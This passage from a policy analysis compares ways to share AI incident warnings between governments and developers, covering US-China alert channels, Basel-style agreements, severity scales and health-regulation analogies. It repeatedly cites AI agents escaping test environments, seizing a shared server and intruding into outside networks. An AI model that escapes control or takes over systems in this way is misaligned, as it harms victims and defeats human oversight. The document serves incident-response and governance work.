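An AI version would need a similar boundary between near misses and harm. The server takeover of 5 July would have qualified for protection, but the later intrusion into Hugging Face probably would not have, because it harmed another company. This would give developers a good reason to report warning signs early, before they lead to an attack that isn't protected.

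Removing names would work less well for AI developers. A report about one pilot is hard to trace among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. According to the AI Incident Database, AI failures also vary much more than aviation failures, so each is easier to recognise. A safe harbour for AI developers would therefore have to limit how officials may use a report rather than rely on hiding who sent it.

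Letting individuals report is the part of the pilots' system that AI regulators could copy most directly. If an OpenAI engineer who saw the agents' message board in late May had been able to report it confidentially to an outside body with technical knowledge, somebody might have connected it with the July takeover.

Australia is considering a safe harbour of a different kind. Its existing "limited use" protections restrict how regulators may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. On the same day as the November plan, the government released the 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review into the Medicare incident. It accepted all of them, including one to explore similar protections for reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee had also asked the government to expand the protections, Piper Alderman reports, but the plan does not mention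 such an expansion. A company could still be punished on evidence that investigators found elsewhere, which seems a fair limit.

In a bilateral exchange, one government's promise to protect a company's report does not bind the other. If OpenAI reported a near miss to Canberra under Australian protection and Canberra forwarded it to Washington, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general might use it in a case against the company. Anticipating this, OpenAI's lawyers might advise it to report only what the law required. The two governments would therefore need to agree that the recipient will honour the sender's protections, including any exemption from public records requests. An American agency could make such a promise only for itself, so protection from private lawsuits or state officials would need legislation.

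### The American and British testing institutes

The United States and Britain have the closest link between governments on frontier AI, but it covers testing rather than incidents. Each country founded an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum committing the institutes to develop common methods, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and carry out at least one joint test. Later that year the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 both institutes looked for weaknesses in the two companies' products and reported them privately so the developers could fix them.

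Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Lee and Hedlin use a newer name for the American body, CAISSI, which adds a reference to superintelligence. They put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year while British developers released one, so the American budget works out at about $250,000 per model.

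Neither institute is a regulator, and both depend largely on developers' consent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the American centre has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that a presidential order of June 2026 kept such access voluntary. In Britain, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, which shows how easily a developer can withhold a model. Britain also seems to have no general duty to report frontier AI incidents. A report described in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* warned some years ago that the responsible department might learn of new harms from the news.

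The political relationship has been less steady than the technical work. In September 2025 the two governments included a partnership between the institutes in a wider technology deal, but the US suspended talks on the deal in December. Even so, the institutes' staff know each other and have experience handling developers' secrets. The institutes could begin with a shared duty desk and a standard form for passing on anything a developer volunteers. They would also be good technical advisers to a joint investigation if another agency had the power to demand the evidence.

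### The Paris call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced in November 2026, has more members than a bilateral arrangement but fewer obligations. Its signatories are ten AI companies and the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Besides early warnings and shutdowns, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, and follow common technical standards.

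The American and Chinese governments have not signed the call, and neither have Google and Meta. Britain and Australia are also not among the six government signatories, although Britain has the best-funded testing institute and Australia suffered the year's most prominent intrusion into a government system. BetaKit reports that the call remains open to new signatories.

It may be most useful as a source of partners for a firmer agreement. Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU, which already has a reporting duty and a legal route for sending reports abroad. Canada could negotiate a confidentiality agreement with the EU and receive reports through that route. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to object because they have already promised early warnings to the same governments.

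### How two bank regulators drew in the rest

In banking, an agreement between two friendly regulators became a world standard. In the early 1980s, bad loans to Latin America showed that many large banks had too little capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses. In 1983 the US Congress told regulators to require banks to hold more capital and to seek similar rules abroad. American banks feared that a stricter rule at home would help their Japanese rivals, which held less capital and so could lend more cheaply.

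Supervisors from the main financial powers had been meeting in the Basel Committee since 1974, but their talks on capital moved slowly. In January 1987 the American bank regulators and the Bank of England went ahead on their own with a joint proposal to measure a bank's capital against the riskiness of its assets. Japan reached an agreement with them later that year. The full committee issued a draft in December and agreed the Basel Accord in July 1988. The accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it.

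The two regulators succeeded largely because they controlled access to New York and London. A bank that wanted to expand internationally needed to operate in both cities, and it could expect the regulators there to apply their joint standard to foreign banks. Other governments could therefore either help write the rule or see their banks follow one they had not written. The bank regulators drew others in by making it worse to stay out, whereas the regime in the worked example with seven developers grows because joining becomes more valuable as others join.

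They also had to compromise. Japanese banks had large shareholdings that had risen in value, and the accord let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains towards part of their capital. This weakened the standard but helped bring in Japan, the country whose absence would have mattered most.

#### Whether AI offers the same leverage

Governments control access to customers. Australia plans to apply its rules to every frontier developer that wants to operate there, and the EU already does something similar. The EU's market is large enough that developers will usually comply. A developer might give up a smaller market, whereas a large international bank could hardly give up New York or London.

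The threat of losing market access also has little force against some companies that could do harm in a country. A bank had to open in London before its weakness could do much harm there, but an AI agent can break into an Australian server even if its developer sells nothing in Australia.

In 1987 American regulators already supervised their own banks and wanted foreigners to accept similar rules. In 2026 most of the leading AI developers are American, but the federal government has no reporting duty to extend to anyone else. If it created one and shared the reports with Britain, the arrangement would immediately cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, without any need for leverage over foreign companies. Those four developers account for most of the incidents known from 2026.

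Leverage would matter more for Chinese developers, but it is weak in their case. They have a large market at home, and many of them publish their models' weights, so foreigners can use the models without the developer having any local business to regulate. Compliance is also harder to check than it was in banking. Supervisors could calculate a bank's capital from its accounts, but an unreported near miss doesn't appear in any published document.

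A common reporting rule would at least be cheaper than the Basel standard, which forced some banks to raise new capital or lend less. The closest equivalent to the Basel Committee is the international network of AI safety institutes, which has existed since 2024 and includes the American, British, Australian, Canadian and EU bodies. The network could use a successful agreement between two members as a draft for the others.

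### How a friendly pair scores on the five tests

Regulators learn of incidents late because they depend on what developers notice and choose to classify as reportable, and because the shortest deadline that covers every reportable incident, New York's, is 72 hours. A regulator would learn sooner if victims could report too, because it could then ask all the developers under its authority to search their logs. California and New York already let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but their definition of such incidents would exclude what happened to most victims of the kind seen in 2026.

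An agreement's coverage depends almost entirely on whether one of the two governments is American. Without the US federal government, the EU and a partner such as Canada or Britain could still cover developers that sell in Europe. California and New York could cover most American developers, but they would need broader definitions and clear authority to share reports abroad.

Governments have more power to act than any consortium, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed, but the reporting laws add little to that power. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Microsoft takes in $1 million in revenue from OpenAI alone about every 22 minutes, so the fine would matter mainly for the publicity it brought.

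A government's reasons to act depend on whether an incident affected its country or involved one of its developers. Australia had good reason to want a faster warning, and it announced a law within two months of OpenAI's notice. The developer's government may worry more about its companies' reputation and their lead over foreign rivals. A reciprocal agreement helps because each government accepts some embarrassment over its own companies in return for warnings about the other's. That exchange is lopsided between the United States and a country with few frontier developers. Britain could instead offer its testing institute's skills, and the EU could offer reports that American companies already have to file in Brussels.

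Friendly regulators do best on openness to later members. The Basel Accord shows that a standard agreed by two regulators can spread if it is precise and the founders are willing to bargain. A pair could make joining easier by publishing its definition of an incident, its report form and its confidentiality terms, and by promising to admit any government that adopts a matching duty to report.

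## The incident channel between the United States and China

An agreement between friendly regulators would have little effect on the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Only the Chinese government can order those companies to report an incident. In September 2026, it agreed with the United States to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Because the two countries are rivals, a warning may arrive when the recipient already suspects an attack.

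### Why a warning asks less than a treaty

A notification channel requires little of the governments that use it. One tells the other what has happened, and each decides for itself how to respond. Arms control limits what each side may build or do, and it usually needs inspections because secret cheating gives a side an advantage. Regulatory cooperation, such as recognising each other's incident reports, needs rules similar enough to compare. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that the two countries can cooperate on incident reporting without shared laws or aligned regulation. Reporting also gives away less than technical cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that helping make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests incident reporting as a safer subject.

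Some Americans want agreements that go further than an incident channel. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the former White House official Chris McGuire favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire himself said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

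Without inspections, neither government can tell whether the other's silence means that nothing has happened. They can use the channel to warn each other, but not to verify that the other is behaving responsibly.

### What the two governments agreed

In May, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments'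 texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

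The difference in names probably has no practical effect, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, but Chinese official texts still use "AI" for the dialogue.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or names an office to receive messages. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. The Chinese list of results in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) includes a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. If an AI incident looked like a military attack, the governments could therefore end up sending messages through both the AI channel and the military one, and would need to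 keep them consistent.

### What followed in November

Bessent described the plans again in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

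Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account does not mention the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal limits on AI but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

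The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. By 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding concerns the use of weapons, so it would not help a duty officer decide whether to send a warning about an escaped agent.

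By early December, no public report showed that officials had held the November round of the AI dialogue or that it had produced triggers, named contacts or a technical body. They may have met privately or treated the Shenzhen summit as the round. Either way, a company or hospital that needed the channel in December would have had no public evidence that either country was staffing it.

### How China presents the channel

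Chinese officials support the channel but do not want it to replace wider negotiations. On 28 September a journalist asked whether the channel reflected the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and alerts. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that the United Nations should be the main venue for governing AI, but that China was also willing to communicate with the United States through government dialogue (Lianhe Zaobao, *AI合作机制偏美方思路*). The American position leaves less room for the channel to expand. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports dialogue but says it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

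Chinese scholars differ on how much to expect. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that the dialogue would give global AI governance two engines (China Media Group, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, 2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a more modest case (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He thinks the mechanism requires only that the two sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. He would start with named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre where Sun works, criticises China for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

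Chip controls still cause friction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the two sides must manage such disputes to stop relations from deteriorating. An incident channel would be unreliable if Beijing could suspend it over chips, which is a good reason to keep it separate from trade talks.

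### From an engineer to the other capital

Suppose an agent being tested by a developer in California gets into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. A warning sent through the channel has to go through at least seven steps.

| Step | Who takes it | What could stop the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the intrusion | An engineer at the developer | Staff miss the alert or treat it as a side effect of the test |
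| Report it | The developer's managers and lawyers | No federal law specifically requires a report, and a frank one could help people who sue the company |
| Understand it | A US agency | The agency lacks technical staff or sits on an incomplete report |
| Approve a message to China | Security, trade and diplomatic officials | They have no agreed threshold, or somebody objects to revealing an American failure |
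| Send it | A US duty officer | The officer does not know whom to contact |
| Accept and believe it | A Chinese duty officer | Nobody answers, or Beijing suspects a trick |
| Tell the hospital | Chinese authorities | They keep the warning secret or cannot identify the right network |

If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would reach the hospital only about 21% of the time. If each step worked 95% of the time, the warning would arrive 70% of the time. The steps also take time. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 84 days to notice the intrusion and decide to report it, even though Australia is an American ally.

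The developer should therefore warn the hospital directly if it can, and tell both governments at the same time. Washington would then need the channel only to assure Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and to tell it who is stopping the agent.

Experts disagree about which events should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Shanghai intrusion would meet Triolo's test immediately but might not meet Chan's until patients were in danger. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical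 infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

These proposals are compatible if the channel has two levels. Technical staff could exchange short notices about any confirmed intrusion by an agent, and alert senior officials only to events that could cause serious harm or look like an act of war. With a single high threshold, the two governments would not use the channel until a serious incident, when they would be least likely to trust it.

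### The information that governments do not have

Lee and Hedlin argue that the most urgent problem is that frontier developers in both countries do not currently give their governments the information those governments would need to send through the channel. In the United States, developers have no binding federal duty to report it.

In China, the difficulty is instead that oversight and expertise are split among many institutions. Lee and Hedlin write that the government has broad authority over technology companies and fewer political obstacles to regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control, but it shares oversight with the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the science ministry and others. Some of these bodies lack technical expertise, and many of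 the best-qualified people work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

The two writers recommend different changes. The United States should make its testing policy binding and require outside audits, with an industry body or a government agency choosing and paying the auditors. In China, the internet regulator could define what companies must report, technical bodies could run the evaluations, and other ministries could handle investment and exports.

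Their argument is strong for near misses and for intrusions that the victim has not noticed, because only the developer's records reveal these, but it is weaker for attacks that victims discover themselves. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour if critical infrastructure is involved. Beijing could therefore ask Washington about an attack on a power company without first receiving information from an AI developer. The channel could start with such enquiries while both governments build their reporting systems, although Washington would still need a way to get answers from its own companies.

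### What earlier hotlines did

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommended that the two countries look to the past for ideas. Three earlier arrangements are useful comparisons because each supplied something the others lacked.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link between Washington and Moscow in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which important messages had taken hours to arrive. The link carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave each side an exact text to translate and consider. Operators staffed it day and night and tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. An AI channel would similarly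 let one side explain an event that the other can see but might misread. However, Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went, and it is much harder to observe what an AI agent is trying to do.

The two governments set up the link without specifying which events they had to report. They specified these eight years later, in the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, and to do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The side whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The agreement did not provide for inspections, which supports the idea that rivals can exchange warnings without them.

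The 1971 agreement also covers events whose cause nobody yet understands, and an AI channel would be most valuable for such events. But the governments that signed the agreement controlled their own nuclear weapons, and their armed forces would normally know if something had gone wrong with one. Private companies run most frontier AI systems, so the American and Chinese governments may not know that there is anything to report.

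The United States and China have had a telephone line between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the Americans had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks. American officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

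Beijing treated the 2023 call as a political conversation that it could refuse to show displeasure. An AI channel would be harder to refuse if it delivered written notices to a technical desk and both sides agreed that accepting a notice had no political meaning. Frequent test messages would quickly show whether one side had stopped answering. A leader could still order the desk to stay silent, but these measures would remove the easiest reasons for doing so.

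### What former negotiators think is feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did this research at GovAI, polled two groups of experts before the September summit. One had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was involved in unofficial (Track II) dialogues on AI safety. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible and how valuable progress would be on twelve possible topics for a government dialogue.

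The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue:

- nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under Biden
- using new AI models to find and close weaknesses in open-source software

The Track II group was more optimistic on almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the topics that ranked highest were threats from chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

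An incident channel is not among the leading topics on either list, so the poll gives it no direct support. The difference between the groups is still informative, because the people who expected less had negotiated with Beijing and seen how official talks fail, while the others had discussed AI safety with Chinese experts unofficially. Kimmel describes several such failures. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets intended to help their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. An AI channel would avoid this second problem if it were triggered by facts, such as an agent's presence in a network, and left questions of intent for later.

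### Agents of unknown origin

Suppose a Chinese electricity company finds several hundred AI agents in its network. They write to one another in English, and nobody in China admits to running them. They might have escaped from an American or Chinese developer's test, or been sent by an American intelligence service or by criminals. If the model were open-weight, identifying it would not show who was responsible.

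Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that in such a case it is unclear how either capital "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". Beijing still has good reason to call, because an American developer may be able to stop the agents within minutes. But a call would reveal that China had found the agents, and perhaps which company was vulnerable and how well it monitors its network. If an American agency was responsible, it could then erase evidence. Beijing should therefore first copy the evidence, isolate the most dangerous controls and check its own developers, provided this takes hours rather than days. It could then send only the source addresses and times of the attacks, without naming the victim.

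Washington might suspect that Beijing was trying to find out which machines American developers use. It could still act on the message without revealing this, by asking cloud providers and developers to search their records and stop whatever they find.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the reply. Suppose it initially sees a 40% chance that the intrusion is deliberate and a 60% chance that it is an American accident. This example leaves out other explanations for simplicity, and all its figures are invented.

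| What Beijing observes | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after a deliberate attack | Beijing's new estimate that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington denies an attack | 100% | 90% | 38% |
| Washington denies it, and the agents stop within hours | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| The agents stop, and the developer's logs confirm an accident | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| The agents do not stop within hours | 30% | 80% | 64% |

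Each row starts from the original 40%. In the second row, for example, a deliberate attack followed by a stop has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and an accident followed by a stop has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. After a stop, the chance that the incident was deliberate is therefore 0.08 out of 0.50, or 16%.

A denial changes little, because an attacker would also deny responsibility. Stopping the agents is more convincing, and logs that Chinese experts can check are better still. The last row shows a danger of having a channel. If Washington promises to search and its developers find nothing, Beijing may become more suspicious than it was before the call. Yet an honest search could easily miss the agents, since OpenAI took days to recognise its own in July. Both governments should agree in advance that finding nothing proves nothing. The government that receives the call should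 also report at fixed intervals on which companies it has asked to search, identifying them by number if their names are sensitive.

### How the two rivals score on the five tests

Neither government is likely to learn of an incident early from its own developers until their reports improve. The governments will learn of incidents sooner when a victim notices the attack, because one government can then ask the other to search. For example, the Chinese electricity company's report could reach the US government before the American developer knew that its agents had escaped.

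Coverage is the pair's greatest advantage. American and Chinese companies build the world's most powerful models, so the two governments have authority over almost all the developers that matter. Regulators from friendly countries cannot offer this coverage. The pair would have less control over copies of open-weight models that people run in other countries.

Each government can also act at home. The United States forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, and Beijing has at least as much authority over Chinese companies. The channel gives neither government the power to stop a system in the other country, so a government that receives a warning still depends on the sender to act.

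The two governments' reasons to use the channel depend on the type of incident. A government has a strong reason to explain an accident that its rival might mistake for an attack, because silence could bring retaliation. It has little reason to admit a near miss that the rival has not noticed, particularly when the admission might help the rival's companies or lead to new restrictions. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during tension, but its survival, in his view, depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could improve its chances of surviving by promising not to publish a notice without consent or use it as grounds for sanctions.

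The pair does worst on openness to later members. Neither text invites other governments to join, and Washington opposes global governance of AI while Beijing prefers the United Nations. The channel also has no third party that could pass warnings to other governments, as the World Health Organization does under the International Health Regulations. If an American AI agent entered Chinese and Australian systems in the same week, Beijing might hear about it through the channel while Canberra waited for an email from the developer. Even without admitting new members, the two governments could reduce that risk by publishing their definition of an incident and their message format, so that other pairs could copy them.

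## Joining separate starts together: shared definitions, levels of access and the order of steps

If Washington and Beijing published their message format, a developers' consortium or a cloud provider could use it too. This interoperability would let the regimes exchange reports while each kept its own rules. International telephone calls work this way. Countries license and tax their phone companies differently, but they agree on country codes and on how calls pass from one network to the next.

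To exchange a warning, two regimes need only agree on how to describe an incident and who may see the details. They could still enforce their rules differently, with New York fining companies, for example, and a consortium expelling them. Uniform rules would take far more agreement, because they would have to settle all seven features of a reporting system that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have occurred, how officials enforce the duty, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

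A common format also saves work as regimes multiply. Six regimes that translated reports directly for one another would need 15 arrangements, one for each pair, but only six with a common format. Interoperability does not help, though, when an incident goes unreported.

Most governments have made little progress on this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work, but fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The report, led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge with contributions from staff at Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, recommends making existing incident classifications and emergency procedures compatible. It suggests drawing on a reporting framework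 from the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. This is a hopeful sign because China is not an OECD member, although the report does not speak for any government or company.

### A common incident record

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a framework of 29 items, selected from 88 in four existing systems. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional.

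That choice suits a public database, where the person reporting an incident may not know whose system was involved. In an emergency, the recipient also needs to know when the incident happened and what to search for. The framework lets others require more items, so a warning system could build on it and remain compatible. The table lists a suggested minimum record for urgent use.

| Item | In the OECD framework | Who should see it |
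|---|---|---|
| What happened and how AI was involved | Compulsory | Everyone who receives the warning |
| Severity and type of harm | Compulsory | Everyone who receives the warning |
| Who is reporting, with a contact available day and night | Identity and email compulsory | The organisations handling the incident |
| When it began, and whether it is still happening | Start date optional | Everyone who receives the warning |
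| Countries affected | Optional | Governments and anyone at risk |
| System and developer, if known | Optional | Investigators at first, then others |
| Network addresses, times and other traces | No separate item | Developers, cloud providers and anyone at risk |
| How the agent escaped | Optional, as steps to reproduce the incident | Vetted investigators, and companies with the same weakness |
| Reference number and version | No separate item | Everyone who receives the warning |

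A victim, a cloud provider and a developer could each report the same agent to a different regime, and officials might count three incidents. A shared reference number would let officials combine the reports and send any correction to everyone who received the original.

The last column gives three levels of access. People at risk get enough information to protect themselves, security teams also get the traces, and a small vetted group gets the method of escape. A regime should pass on the most sensitive details only to regimes that accept the sender's restrictions. Regimes also need to vet people before an incident, because a background check could take longer than the attack.

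Deadlines can differ as long as delays do not add up. If a warning passes through three organisations and each may hold it for 24 hours, it can arrive three days late even if everyone obeys the rules. A better rule would start one clock when somebody first discovers the incident and give each intermediary an hour to forward the record. Full reports could still follow each regime's own timetable.

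### Why AI incidents are harder to grade than nuclear ones

Nuclear regulators have shared a severity scale since 1990. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from Level 1, an anomaly, to Level 7, a major accident. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Officials rate an event in three areas and use the highest result:

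- harm to people and the environment
- damage to the barriers that contain radiation
- failures of defence in depth, the layers of protection that should stop a fault from becoming an accident

Under the third area, near misses can be rated up to Level 3 even when no radiation escapes. Almost 80 countries have appointed a national officer for INES, and the IAEA encourages them to share information about events at Level 2 or above.

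Even with this scale, early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident Level 4 on 12 March 2011, Level 5 on 18 March and Level 7 on 12 April. A three-level difference means a roughly thousandfold difference in severity. JAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale* describes INES as a tool for explaining an event's significance to the public, which is a good reason not to delay an urgent AI warning until the incident has been rated.

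AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose, a physical quantity that experts in any country can measure. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria to ten AI incidents to see which warranted an international response. Five called for international coordination, two called for an alert, and three needed no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role.

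They worked less well when many small harms added up. At its peak, xAI's Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The case scored Level 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach Level 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. The researchers still classed it as needing escalation after counting the images together, so their own judgement seems to have made up for this gap in the scale.

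Another difficulty is that different people often see the danger and the harm. A developer may know that somebody has stolen a model without knowing what the thief did with it, and a victim may not know what caused the damage. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate three kinds of event without waiting for confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system.

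An AI scale could borrow INES's method of rating an event in separate areas and using the highest rating. One rating would cover harm and another loss of control. The intrusion into Hugging Face might then score 2 for harm and 4 for loss of control, so it would count as a 4. INES does not allow a rating that high without real damage. Allowing it makes sense for AI, because an agent that has done little harm so far may still be running.

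### What the International Health Regulations show about a duty to warn

The International Health Regulations require countries to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. An older version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members adopted a much broader one in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and it took effect in 2007. It works like this:

1. Each country has an office that the WHO can reach at any time.
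2. The country assesses reports of urgent events within 48 hours.
3. It notifies the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event could become an international emergency.
4. The WHO may also use unofficial reports. It can ask the country to confirm them and should get a first reply within 24 hours.

A country must give notice of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For any other event, officials ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The country must give notice if at least two answers are yes.

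This test would have worked well for OpenAI's server takeover of 5 July 2026. Nobody had suffered serious harm, but the event was unusual, and agents that could seize a shared server could plausibly reach other companies. Those two positive answers would have required the company to send a warning before it understood the cause.

In early 2020, the WHO's power to use unofficial reports proved as important as governments' duty to notify it. The system spread the first warning quickly, though not as its designers had intended. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website and from an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for details the next day, received them on 3 January and alerted all member governments on 5 January.

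The response was much slower. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency, and the WHO did not declare one until 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first meeting. It also found that many governments waited through February to see what would happen, although the declaration was the WHO's highest alert.

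Mengesha concludes that countries' capacity lags behind their formal promises, so institutions should start practising early. That is sensible, but by 2020 the Regulations had been in force for more than 12 years, and practice had not given governments a strong enough reason to act. The Regulations also did not reward candour. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days. An AI regime should therefore accept warnings from victims and researchers, require a quick reply, and protect those who report early. It should also settle in advance what recipients will do with a warning.

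### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha designed his registry to settle those responses in advance. A public authority would run it. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but does not improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file if-then plans for each scenario, stating what triggers action, what they will do, and how much money and staff they have set aside.

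The authority would date the plans, compare them and look for gaps. Suppose a developer plans to respond to an escaped agent by asking its cloud provider to cut the network, the provider plans to act only on a government's request, and the government plans to wait for the developer's full report. A reviewer who read all three plans could see in an afternoon that, although each looks reasonable alone, together they could leave the agent running for days.

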